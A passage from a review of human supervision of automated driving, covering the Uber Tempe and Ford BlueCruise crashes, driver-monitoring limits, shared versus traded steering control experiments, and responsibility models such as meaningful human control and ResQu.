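The experiment is also only indirect evidence about delegation, because all the drivers were still steering. Mas and colleagues cite two simulator studies of emergency braking that come closer to comparing drivers who hand over a function with drivers who keep it. In 1995, Nilsson found more collisions among drivers using adaptive cruise control, which controlled their speed for them, than among drivers without it. In 2010, Koustanaï and colleagues found fewer collisions among drivers with a forward collision warning, which left them in control of their speed.

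### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with experimental software that did all the driving on a mapped route. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

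The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensors and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
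| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
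| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement and predicted her path again without it, usually as if she were standing still.

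Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

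When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Immediately braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller because Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could increase.

The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, more than ten minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see considerably better than the car's video suggests, in which the woman appears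 only about two seconds before the collision.

The operator had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had put two people in each car but later removed one. A camera pointed at the remaining operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, so in practice nobody was checking her.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brake module had no way to determine which system had authority if both sent it commands.

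Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. Still, the system was an independent check that didn't depend on anyone's attention. After the crash, Uber made it available while Uber's own software was driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

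### Tesla and Ford drivers

The Tempe operator was a trained employee, but systems sold to the public rely on ordinary drivers to do a similar job without a supervisor or a shift rota. *Partial automation*, which SAE calls level 2, steers and controls speed while the driver watches for hazards and takes over when the system fails.

In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, while its driver was playing a game on his phone. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) cites this as a clear case of intentional misuse, as distinct from mind-wandering caused by having too little to do. In all its earlier investigations of partial automation, the NTSB had found that inattention from overreliance was part of the probable cause. Like other accident records, these investigations leave out the trips on which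 a driver caught the error.

The 2026 report covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode. On 24 February 2024, one travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a San Antonio motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another travelling at 72 mph hit two stationary cars in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both cars' drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved before the impact.

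The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station and kept looking at the screen. In each case the driver directly ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier, so the hazard was avoidable, though perhaps only just, since the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers.

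Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, a radar and camera can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars braking suddenly for nothing in fast traffic. The owner's manual warns that the system does not avoid crashes, but it does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was still on in the San Antonio car, but it required both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond reliably to a stopped car in such conditions.

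Driver supervision was almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car at motorway speed, and drivers had not learned this from the manual. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes Ford's response that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because equipment can work as designed and still require more supervision than drivers give it.

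A later Tesla crash involved the opposite error. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 driver in Texas who overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls the system Full Self-Driving in what appears to be the same case. With either system, the driver's command was wrong but took effect, as it would have to if a person must always have the last word.

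### How a car checks that its driver is watching

The older of the two main methods cars use to monitor drivers is a sensor in the steering system that measures the torque the driver applies. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise shows a visual reminder after 15 seconds without any torque, followed by stronger alerts.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of a driver's attention. The sensor can register a hand resting on the wheel while the driver reads a message, or even a weight hung from one side. It may also miss an attentive driver who holds the wheel too lightly on a straight road.

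The newer method uses a camera. Ford's sits on top of the steering column and estimates where the driver is looking from the eyes and the position of the head. The software divides the surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen zone.

If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, an alert appears on the instrument display, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent and include a vibration or similar signal, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. This is a reasonable response to a driver who has fainted with their head down, but it is much weaker against one who keeps glancing up, because on this car a 0.2-second look at the road was normally enough to restart the five-second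 timer.

A driver could therefore keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 without ever receiving an alert. Their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 150 metres during each look away.

The San Antonio driver's pattern was less extreme. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and back at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

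A monitor could add up the looks away instead of restarting the timer. If it allowed at most 10 seconds of them in any 30, it would have detected this driver's distraction at least about five seconds before the crash. A car must already detect repeated short looks away to earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The NTSB has asked Ford to include the same detection in its new vehicles.

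But another alert might not have saved anyone. This driver had already received two alerts for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and after the second he went back to the screen. A driver can respond to an alert by looking at the road without taking in what is there. A stronger design might end hands-free driving for the rest of the journey after two or three alerts, which would give drivers a reason to avoid triggering them.

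In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The software classified him as looking at the windscreen every time, because the camera faced the driver and could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

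| What the car measures | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque on the wheel | A driver who has let go | A driver who is holding the wheel but looking elsewhere |
| Continuous time looking away | One long distraction | Many short ones with brief glances at the road |
| Direction of gaze | Eyes on the centre screen or the floor | A phone held in line with the road, or a mind that is elsewhere |
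| Variation in the driver's steering | Drowsiness while driving by hand | Drowsiness while the car is steering |

The last row describes a separate Ford feature that checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness. It can't work during BlueCruise because the driver isn't steering. Handing over steering therefore removes one of the better signs of whether the driver is fit to take it back. Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction but not drowsiness or impairment.

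### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Partial automation could prevent crashes even if drivers supervise it badly. Fatigue doesn't affect its ability to keep the car in its lane, and it keeps a steady distance from the car in front. But the NTSB cites studies of real driving, the latest from 2025, in which people using partial automation handled phones and screens more, or looked away from the road for longer, than when driving by hand. As of 2026, US crash data are too incomplete to determine whether the benefit outweighs the distraction.

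Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars that were using partial automation. But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, when the driver described it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. The car was sending Ford driving data, but not signs of a crash such as airbag deployment, and the data from that journey ended five and a half minutes before the crash.

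The NTSB also found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and where their information comes from. A company that collects good data from its cars could therefore appear to have a more dangerous system.

A crash rate also requires a figure for distance. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that Ford's customers have driven more than a billion miles hands-free. Fatal crashes are so rare that even this distance may be too short for a reliable comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that people driving by hand on the same roads have six fatal crashes per billion miles, and that cars in hands-free mode have three in a billion miles. If the true rate in hands-free mode were also six, chance would still produce three or fewer about 15% of the time. Less serious crashes are more common, so they would allow a comparison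 after fewer miles, but a manufacturer is less likely to hear about them.

Choosing a fair comparison is also difficult. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped motorways with visible lane markings, so comparing it with all driving would make it look safer than it is. Comparing cars that have partial automation with cars that don't would not show the effect of that automation alone, because the equipped cars usually also have automatic emergency braking. The halving of rear-end crashes in studies of emergency braking is not evidence that lane centring prevents crashes. A fair test would compare the same models on the same roads at the same times of day, with the automation on and off, and would count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over.

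### What US regulators have done

When the NTSB adopted its BlueCruise report on 31 March 2026, the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring and did not require cars to record whether partial automation was steering at the time of a crash. The NTSB can only recommend such rules.

In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board asked for data on automation to be recorded. In 2024, NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add data on automation. It planned a further rule that might have done so, but dropped it in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new car models to capture the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems, which in practice covers much of the same information.

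The NTSB closed its old recommendations, judging that they had been handled unacceptably, and issued new ones. It wants NHTSA to require automatic crash notification to manufacturers, recording of the automation's status and alerts, and driver monitoring that can limit disengagement and misuse. On 14 April, it asked the Secretary of Transportation for guidelines on how manufacturers should design these systems, including maximum speeds that suit what the sensors can do (NTSB, 2026).

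A recently issued federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles, highway speeds and darkness, the conditions in which Ford's system did not respond in the two BlueCruise crashes. If cars meet the standard, less will depend on the driver's attention. NHTSA has also missed a legal deadline for requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. Such technology might have stopped the Philadelphia driver from setting off. NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation into the two crashes, according to WardsAuto.

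### What would show that supervision is a real check

Supervision doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. For any type of hazard, a supervised machine does better than a person driving alone if

machine's miss rate × share of those misses the supervisor fails to catch < miss rate of a person driving alone.

Suppose that a person driving by hand fails to respond to one hazard in 10,000, and the machine misses one in 100. For the two together to miss fewer hazards than the person driving alone, the person supervising has to catch more than 99% of the machine's misses. The supervisor can therefore be up to 100 times as likely to miss a hazard as when driving. But if the machine misses every hazard of a certain kind, the supervisor has to catch more than 99.99% of them, which means being at least as alert as someone who is driving.

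Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control was in that second position for stopped vehicles. Emergency braking might still act, but it is also available to someone driving by hand, so it gives partial automation no advantage. For this hazard, partial automation could match ordinary driving only if its users watched the road as closely as other drivers, and the studies of glances suggest that they don't. The formula also leaves out errors that the machine introduces, such as steering towards a barrier, which the driver has to catch.

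Experimenters should measure the share of the machine's failures that supervisors catch in time. They could do this on a test track by making lane centring drift without warning, testing both beginners and drivers who have used the system for months. Comparing the two groups would also test whether experience improves supervision, as Hoc and colleagues expected, or erodes it. To show with 95% confidence that drivers catch at least 95% of such drifts, the experimenters would need to see drivers catch 59 in a row.

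Drivers on a track expect trouble, as simulator crews do, so the experiment would need supporting data from ordinary roads. Manufacturers could record each time lane centring let the car drift towards the edge of the lane, how far it had drifted before the driver corrected it, and what the driver had been looking at. They would also have to record the times when the driver did nothing and the car recovered by itself. In those cases supervision failed without causing a crash, so the records would reveal a weak check long before anyone was hurt.

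## Does acting on the same controls reduce conflict or create it?

Haptic shared control keeps the driver steering rather than idly supervising, but the driver then feels every harmless difference between their own steering style and the machine's, as well as the machine's mistakes. Few experiments compare shared and traded control directly, and their results depend a good deal on whether the experimenters arranged for the machine or the driver to make the error.

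### Eight failures in 14 minutes

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. They drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road with one lane in each direction, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. The car kept itself at 50 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer.

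The machine steered along a recorded path. In every automated trial that path cut across a motorcyclist, as if the sensors had missed the motorcycle, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. Drivers got no warning of the failure, and the motorcyclist's position changed between trials so that they could not learn it. After one trial of manual driving, each person drove four trials with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. The eight trials took about 14 minutes.

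In traded control, the machine gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m, about the weight of a small apple hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second, the machine gradually took the steering back.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
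| Time to react to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
| Driver's highest torque | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
| Average steering conflict | No clear difference | 0.10 |

George and colleagues predicted less conflict under shared control but did not find it. Drivers seem to have disagreed with the machine about as much in both modes, though under shared control they pushed against it more often and more gently. With 24 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

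The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had to define a response differently in each mode. They counted one under shared control whenever the driver's torque began to oppose the machine's, but under traded control only when the driver took the steering away from the machine. Peak torque and time to collision are comparable across the two modes, and both favour shared control.

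Traded control produced as much conflict, which is a little surprising because the machine should give up control at the lightest push. Some drivers complained of abrupt takeovers and of having to readjust after them. Because the machine took control back after a second, some drivers probably also had to overrule it more than once during the same manoeuvre.

### Feeling in control

After each trial, the drivers rated the experience from 1 to 10. They gave shared control higher scores than traded control for having sufficient control, understanding the machine, working with it, safety and trust. They felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. The researchers had told them beforehand that the system might fail and that they would have to intervene, which may explain much of that result. One driver, however, felt less responsible when the shared steering forced a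 movement, and another when traded control left their hands with nothing to do.

George and colleagues treat the differences in ratings between the two modes as exploratory. They had not predicted these differences and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The data confirmed one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The more the two torques opposed each other, the less the driver felt that the machine understood them. But the machine followed a recorded path and did not adapt to whoever was driving. A driver can therefore feel understood just because the machine's steering happens to suit them, and may then be slower to suspect that it has missed a motorcycle.

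Drivers who reacted later to the failure reported feeling more in control, a statistically significant result opposite to the prediction. George and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel in control when they have little real power over the outcome, so the ratings are poor evidence of which design gives drivers more of that power.

The drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. The controllers were deliberately simple. The shared controller did not adapt its path to the driver, and the traded controller lacked an audible takeover request that might have shortened reactions. George and colleagues therefore offer the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and do not claim a general ranking of the two designs. They also note that the human was always the better driver in this experiment, and that the case where the automation drives better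 still needs to be tested.

### Collisions when the driver is wrong

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have tested something close to that opposite case, in which drivers start to change lanes into the path of another car. In Itoh and Inagaki's simulator comparison, soft and hard protection both improved safety, and hard protection prevented more collisions. Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the warning and soft protection. Inagaki and Sheridan reported lower acceptance of hard protection, so drivers' dislike of it may depend on how the car introduces it.

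Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, report collision counts from later experiments with three systems. The first, soft protection, raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 to 9.6 N·m. The second, hard protection, disconnected the steering wheel and steered the car itself, so the driver controlled only the speed. The third, an adaptive system, stiffened the wheel for hazards the driver could see and took over the steering only for a car in the blind spot.

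| Hazards | No help | Soft protection | Adaptive system | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some beyond what the systems could detect | Not tested | 39 collisions in 96 runs | Not tested | 43 in 96 |
| All within what the systems could detect | 27 in 40 | 10 in 40 | 5 in 40 | 0 in 40 |

The second row shows about as good a result as hard protection could achieve. In the ten collisions with soft protection, drivers presumably pushed through the resistance.

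In the first row, hard protection has no advantage. One hazard in that experiment was a car approaching too fast for the systems to detect. In another, the car in front stopped suddenly after the driver or the system broke off a lane change. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, uses a similar example, in which a petrol tanker brakes hard in front of a driver while the machine is blocking the driver's lane change. The drivers in both experiments assumed their systems were completely reliable.

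The simulator also biased the comparison towards the automation, because it did not show the blind spot and drivers could not check it by looking over their shoulder. On a real road, that check might have prevented some of the 27 collisions that happened without help.

In the second experiment, drivers trusted the adaptive system more than hard protection, although only hard protection had prevented every collision. Muslim and Itoh regard the adaptive system as the best balance, but the collision counts do not show how it behaves when the lane is empty.

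Training seemed to make a large difference. Forty-two drivers used a simulator once a week for four weeks. They had 77 collisions in 168 runs without help, then 26 with the adaptive system after reading its manual, 8 after practical training and none in the last session. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and credit training with improving drivers' trust and understanding. But the drivers met the same four kinds of hazard every week, and no comparison group practised without the system, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to anticipate the hazards.

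The machine was set up to be wrong in every automated trial of the Delft experiment and right in every hazardous trial of the second Tsukuba experiment. Unsurprisingly, the Delft results favoured a design that is easy to overrule, while the Tsukuba results favoured one that nobody can overrule. In real traffic the machine is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, in proportions that neither experiment measured.

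### When guidance stops or steers the wrong way

Automated guidance can stop without warning. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which this happened just before a bend. The drivers who had been sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

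That strongly supports keeping hands on the wheel, but this is also the kind of failure that shared control handles best, because a driver who is already steering only has to steer a little more when the motor stops pushing. A motor that pushes the wrong way is harder to deal with.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues tested that case in 2020, in a separate experiment from the one with 11 drivers. Their automation steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. When it steered correctly, there were no collisions under traded control, but there were some under shared control because the driver also had to steer correctly. When the automation did nothing or steered into traffic, traded control led to more collisions than shared control.

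De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in the other 1%. He expected 10 with traded control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He calculated that traded control would cause fewer collisions than shared control even if the automation steered into traffic in a quarter of the emergencies. This implies that drivers with strong guidance crashed in more than four out of five of the cases in which the automation steered into traffic. They could feel that something was wrong, but most could not correct it in time.

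The estimate has two weaknesses. It starts with 1,000 real emergencies, so it leaves out the times when the machine would swerve on a safe road. Also, "traded control" in this experiment disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not take over. The definitions used for lane changes would class that as hard protection. In the 2026 experiment, "traded control" meant that the machine released control when the driver applied 0.2 N·m of torque. Because the term covers both almost complete driver authority and none, a result about one arrangement is not evidence about the other.

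Much less is known about how months of guidance affect drivers' own habits. Research on learning movements suggests that physically guiding people does not help them learn and may hinder it, so drivers might steer less well when the guidance is off. De Winter suggests that shared control may even be worse for drivers' skills than traded control, because drivers would keep switching between manual driving and a car whose steering feels different. He dismisses the opposite claim as speculation, but he has no long-term data for his own suggestion either.

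### The debate in Delft

De Winter and colleagues argued about shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years before writing the debate down. Abbink, also an author of the 2026 experiment, defends shared control. De Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter.

Abbink's best argument is that the driver should already be steering when the automation fails, because manufacturers still hold the driver responsible for stepping in, often without notice. He accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility while it is on. He excludes emergency braking because it acts only at the last moment and drivers don't rely on it for ordinary driving.

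De Winter objects that this removes the most successful example of traded control from the debate. His best argument is that people are the main source of danger on the road, where about 1.35 million die each year, and that a design that needs the driver's input is still exposed to the driver's mistakes. He thinks shared control offers little in return. In one simulator study, it reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers in the same study also went faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, so they may have given up some of the extra safety for speed.

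Petermeijer finds weaknesses in both sides' arguments. There is little evidence for Abbink's assumption that keeping hands on the wheel keeps a driver's attention on the road over long periods. De Winter blames nearly all crashes on human error, but this partly reflects laws that make the driver responsible for the car.

Petermeijer also cites a test-track study that he and other colleagues published in 2022, in which the same algorithm steered a car too close to a parked one. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Shared control let them correct the path and keep the assistance, but they had to push against it. Drivers preferred shared control, though both are likely to annoy people.

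The paper ends by proposing that the choice between traded and shared control should depend on the surroundings. Traded control suits structured roads, where the car can warn the driver well in advance or bring itself to safety. Shared control suits more complex roads, where the automation's failures can't be predicted. In dense city traffic, the driver may have to steer alone. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis, and his curves for it are not based on measurements.

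It is a sensible compromise, but the type of road is a poor guide by itself. The two BlueCruise crashes happened on motorways, which are among the most structured roads, and the cars gave no warning because they had not recognised the stopped vehicles. A better test, which Abbink and colleagues proposed in 2018, is whether the machine can recognise its limits and announce them in time.

### Conflict that informs and conflict that tires

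Hoc's distinction between useful and harmful interference also applies to forces on a steering wheel. A brief push is useful if it makes the driver look again at the lane, or lets the driver correct the machine before the car has moved far. A push is harmful if it continues after the driver has looked and decided, or if the driver can't tell the reason for it.

The usual measurements of conflict do not distinguish a driver preventing a crash from one who prefers a different path. George and colleagues measured conflict by multiplying the opposing torques and averaging the result over the whole trial. A driver and machine pushing against each other with 2 N·m each for one second add as much to that average as they would with 1 N·m each for four seconds. The first case could be a driver steering to avoid a motorcyclist, and the second a driver who wants to take a bend on a different line from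 the car's.

In George and colleagues' study, drivers under shared control who had more conflict with the machine tended to report having more control, perhaps because the car followed their input when they pushed. Drivers also described gentle forces as helpful and strong ones as intrusive. George and colleagues recommend studying individual moments of disagreement instead of averages. For each one, a researcher would need to establish whether the driver or the car was right, which one gave way, and whether the force changed what the driver did.

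Under Bhardwaj's rule, described earlier, the machine pushes harder the longer a disagreement lasts. The growing force may wake up a driver who is drifting, but if the driver is deliberately keeping away from a motorcyclist, it makes the right action increasingly tiring. A force that rises briefly and then fades if the driver holds firm would avoid this, but it would also give way to a driver who holds firm but is wrong.

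### What a long trial would have to measure

In the 2026 experiment, each driver faced a dangerous failure about every 100 seconds and knew that failures were possible, so they had little chance to become complacent. A driver whose car failed this way once in 100 hours would need 800 hours to experience eight failures, and could spend most of that time learning to trust the car. Shared control might keep this driver alert, or the driver might learn to rest both hands on the wheel and let the motor steer.

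A field trial could find out by giving drivers the same car with the same steering software and randomly assigning them to shared or traded control for a year. It would need to record:

- both torques and the machine's intended path, with video of the road, so that reviewers can judge who was right in each conflict;
- the same data on drifts and glances that a study of lane centring would need;
- how often drivers switched the assistance off, and whether they found it tiring;
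- speed, steering and glances during a week without assistance before the trial and another after it, to detect lost skills and changed habits.

The trial might need only a few hundred drivers. Suppose drivers catch 95% of the machine's steering errors in time with shared control and 90% with traded control. Researchers would need about 435 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the machine made one such error every 5,000 kilometres, 145 drivers in each group would meet that many in a year by driving 15,000 kilometres each. Researchers would need somewhat more drivers than this, because a driver who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next.

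## Who answers for the outcome, and what the rules require

If lane centring steers towards a barrier and the driver corrects it half a second too late, the driver will usually be held responsible for the crash. George and colleagues point out that drivers of partly automated cars remain legally responsible even though they do less of the driving, while manufacturers often use disclaimers to try to avoid responsibility for the result.

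Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish *role responsibility* from *causal responsibility*. Role responsibility consists of the duties a designer assigns to a person, such as supervising lane centring. Causal responsibility is what that person actually contributes to the outcome. Someone with a large role and little influence can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails.

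### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a proposal for closing this gap. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons for and against the action.

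The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. In an example from *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, so the car should do it in a way the driver considers smooth. Uber's test car failed this condition because its software could not respond properly to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

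Under the *tracing* condition, responsibility for the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one human. If an engineer decides that cruise control should ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, and understands what could happen, responsibility for that behaviour traces to the engineer or to the manager who approved it. It is much harder to trace it to a driver who was never told about the limit.

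A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Responsibility for the Germanwings crash traces easily to the co-pilot, but the autopilot tracked only his commands, not the passengers' reasons for wanting to stay alive.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires that a person be able to override the system. According to *CARE Drive* (2026), tracking applies even when no human is directly operating the system. An airbag can respond to a passenger's reasons even though the passenger can't stop it. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with some hard protections that Billings would have rejected.

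The tracking condition is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. A driver who starts to move into an occupied lane has a reason to change lanes, but the person in the other car has a reason not to be hit. George and colleagues note that a car can respond more to the driver's immediate reasons or to those of people further away, such as regulators. A speed limiter responds more to the regulators' reasons. Someone still needs the authority to decide whose reasons prevail.

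*Meaningful human control* (2021) presents tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for such control, but notes that designers still lack a general account of how to meet them. Liu and Xu add that no definition of meaningful human control is universally accepted. For now, the two conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a design than as a legal test.

### How much the person contributes

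Douer and Meyer's ResQu model puts a number on causal responsibility. It measures how much of the outcome remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything the machine detected, concluded and chose:

person's share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the outcome, such as whether the car brakes, and Y is everything the machine did. H measures uncertainty, and is zero if the outcome is certain and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows Y. In the model, all of it comes from the person.

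Suppose a machine advises a driver to brake half of the time and not to brake the other half, and the driver always makes the final decision. The driver's share of the responsibility then depends on how often they depart from the advice.

| How often the driver departs from the advice | Driver's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 1 time in 10 | 47% |
| Half the time | 100% |
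| Always | 0% |

The driver has the last word in every row. A driver who always follows the advice never makes any difference to the outcome.

It can be rational to always follow a machine's advice. In Douer and Meyer's worked example of a weapon system that classifies targets, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at distinguishing targets from other objects. The share is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person with worse information has little to add.

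The person can still contribute by valuing errors differently from the machine. A driver who hardly minds an unnecessary stop, for example, might brake on much weaker evidence than the software would. When the machine is three times as good as the person, a more than tenfold difference in how much evidence the two need before acting raises the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

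The model gives the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve an action (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and to one who can only veto it (level 6), because it assumes that people are perfectly rational and always manage to make their choice. In a car, a driver with two seconds to veto a manoeuvre is much worse off than one whose approval the car must wait for.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a machine's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

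The model measures influence, whether or not it helps. A driver who decided by flipping a coin would have a share of 100%. One who always did the opposite of the advice would have a share of zero, because the advice would predict their actions perfectly.

The share is also an average, which seriously limits its use in supervised driving. Over an hour of lane centring, the driver may contribute almost nothing. But if a stopped car that the system can't detect appears ahead, only the driver can respond. A low average is no excuse for a driver who wasn't looking, nor is it evidence that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

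*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops a measure better suited to individual moments on the road. It estimates how much one road user's movement reduces another's options. For example, a car that pulls alongside a motorcyclist and leaves only two of ten safe paths has removed 80% of them. A court could use such a figure as evidence about who caused a crash, but would still have to decide who was to blame.

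### What the Convention on Road Traffic requires

Article 13 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances and to always be able to perform every manoeuvre required of them. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Read literally, these articles would rarely allow a machine to block a driver's steering.

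An amendment to Article 8 took effect on 23 March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, gives the wording. A system that influences how a vehicle drives now satisfies both articles if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

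Under the Convention, the override is therefore an alternative to meeting the UN regulations rather than a general right. The Convention allows hard protection in a car if a UN regulation allows it.

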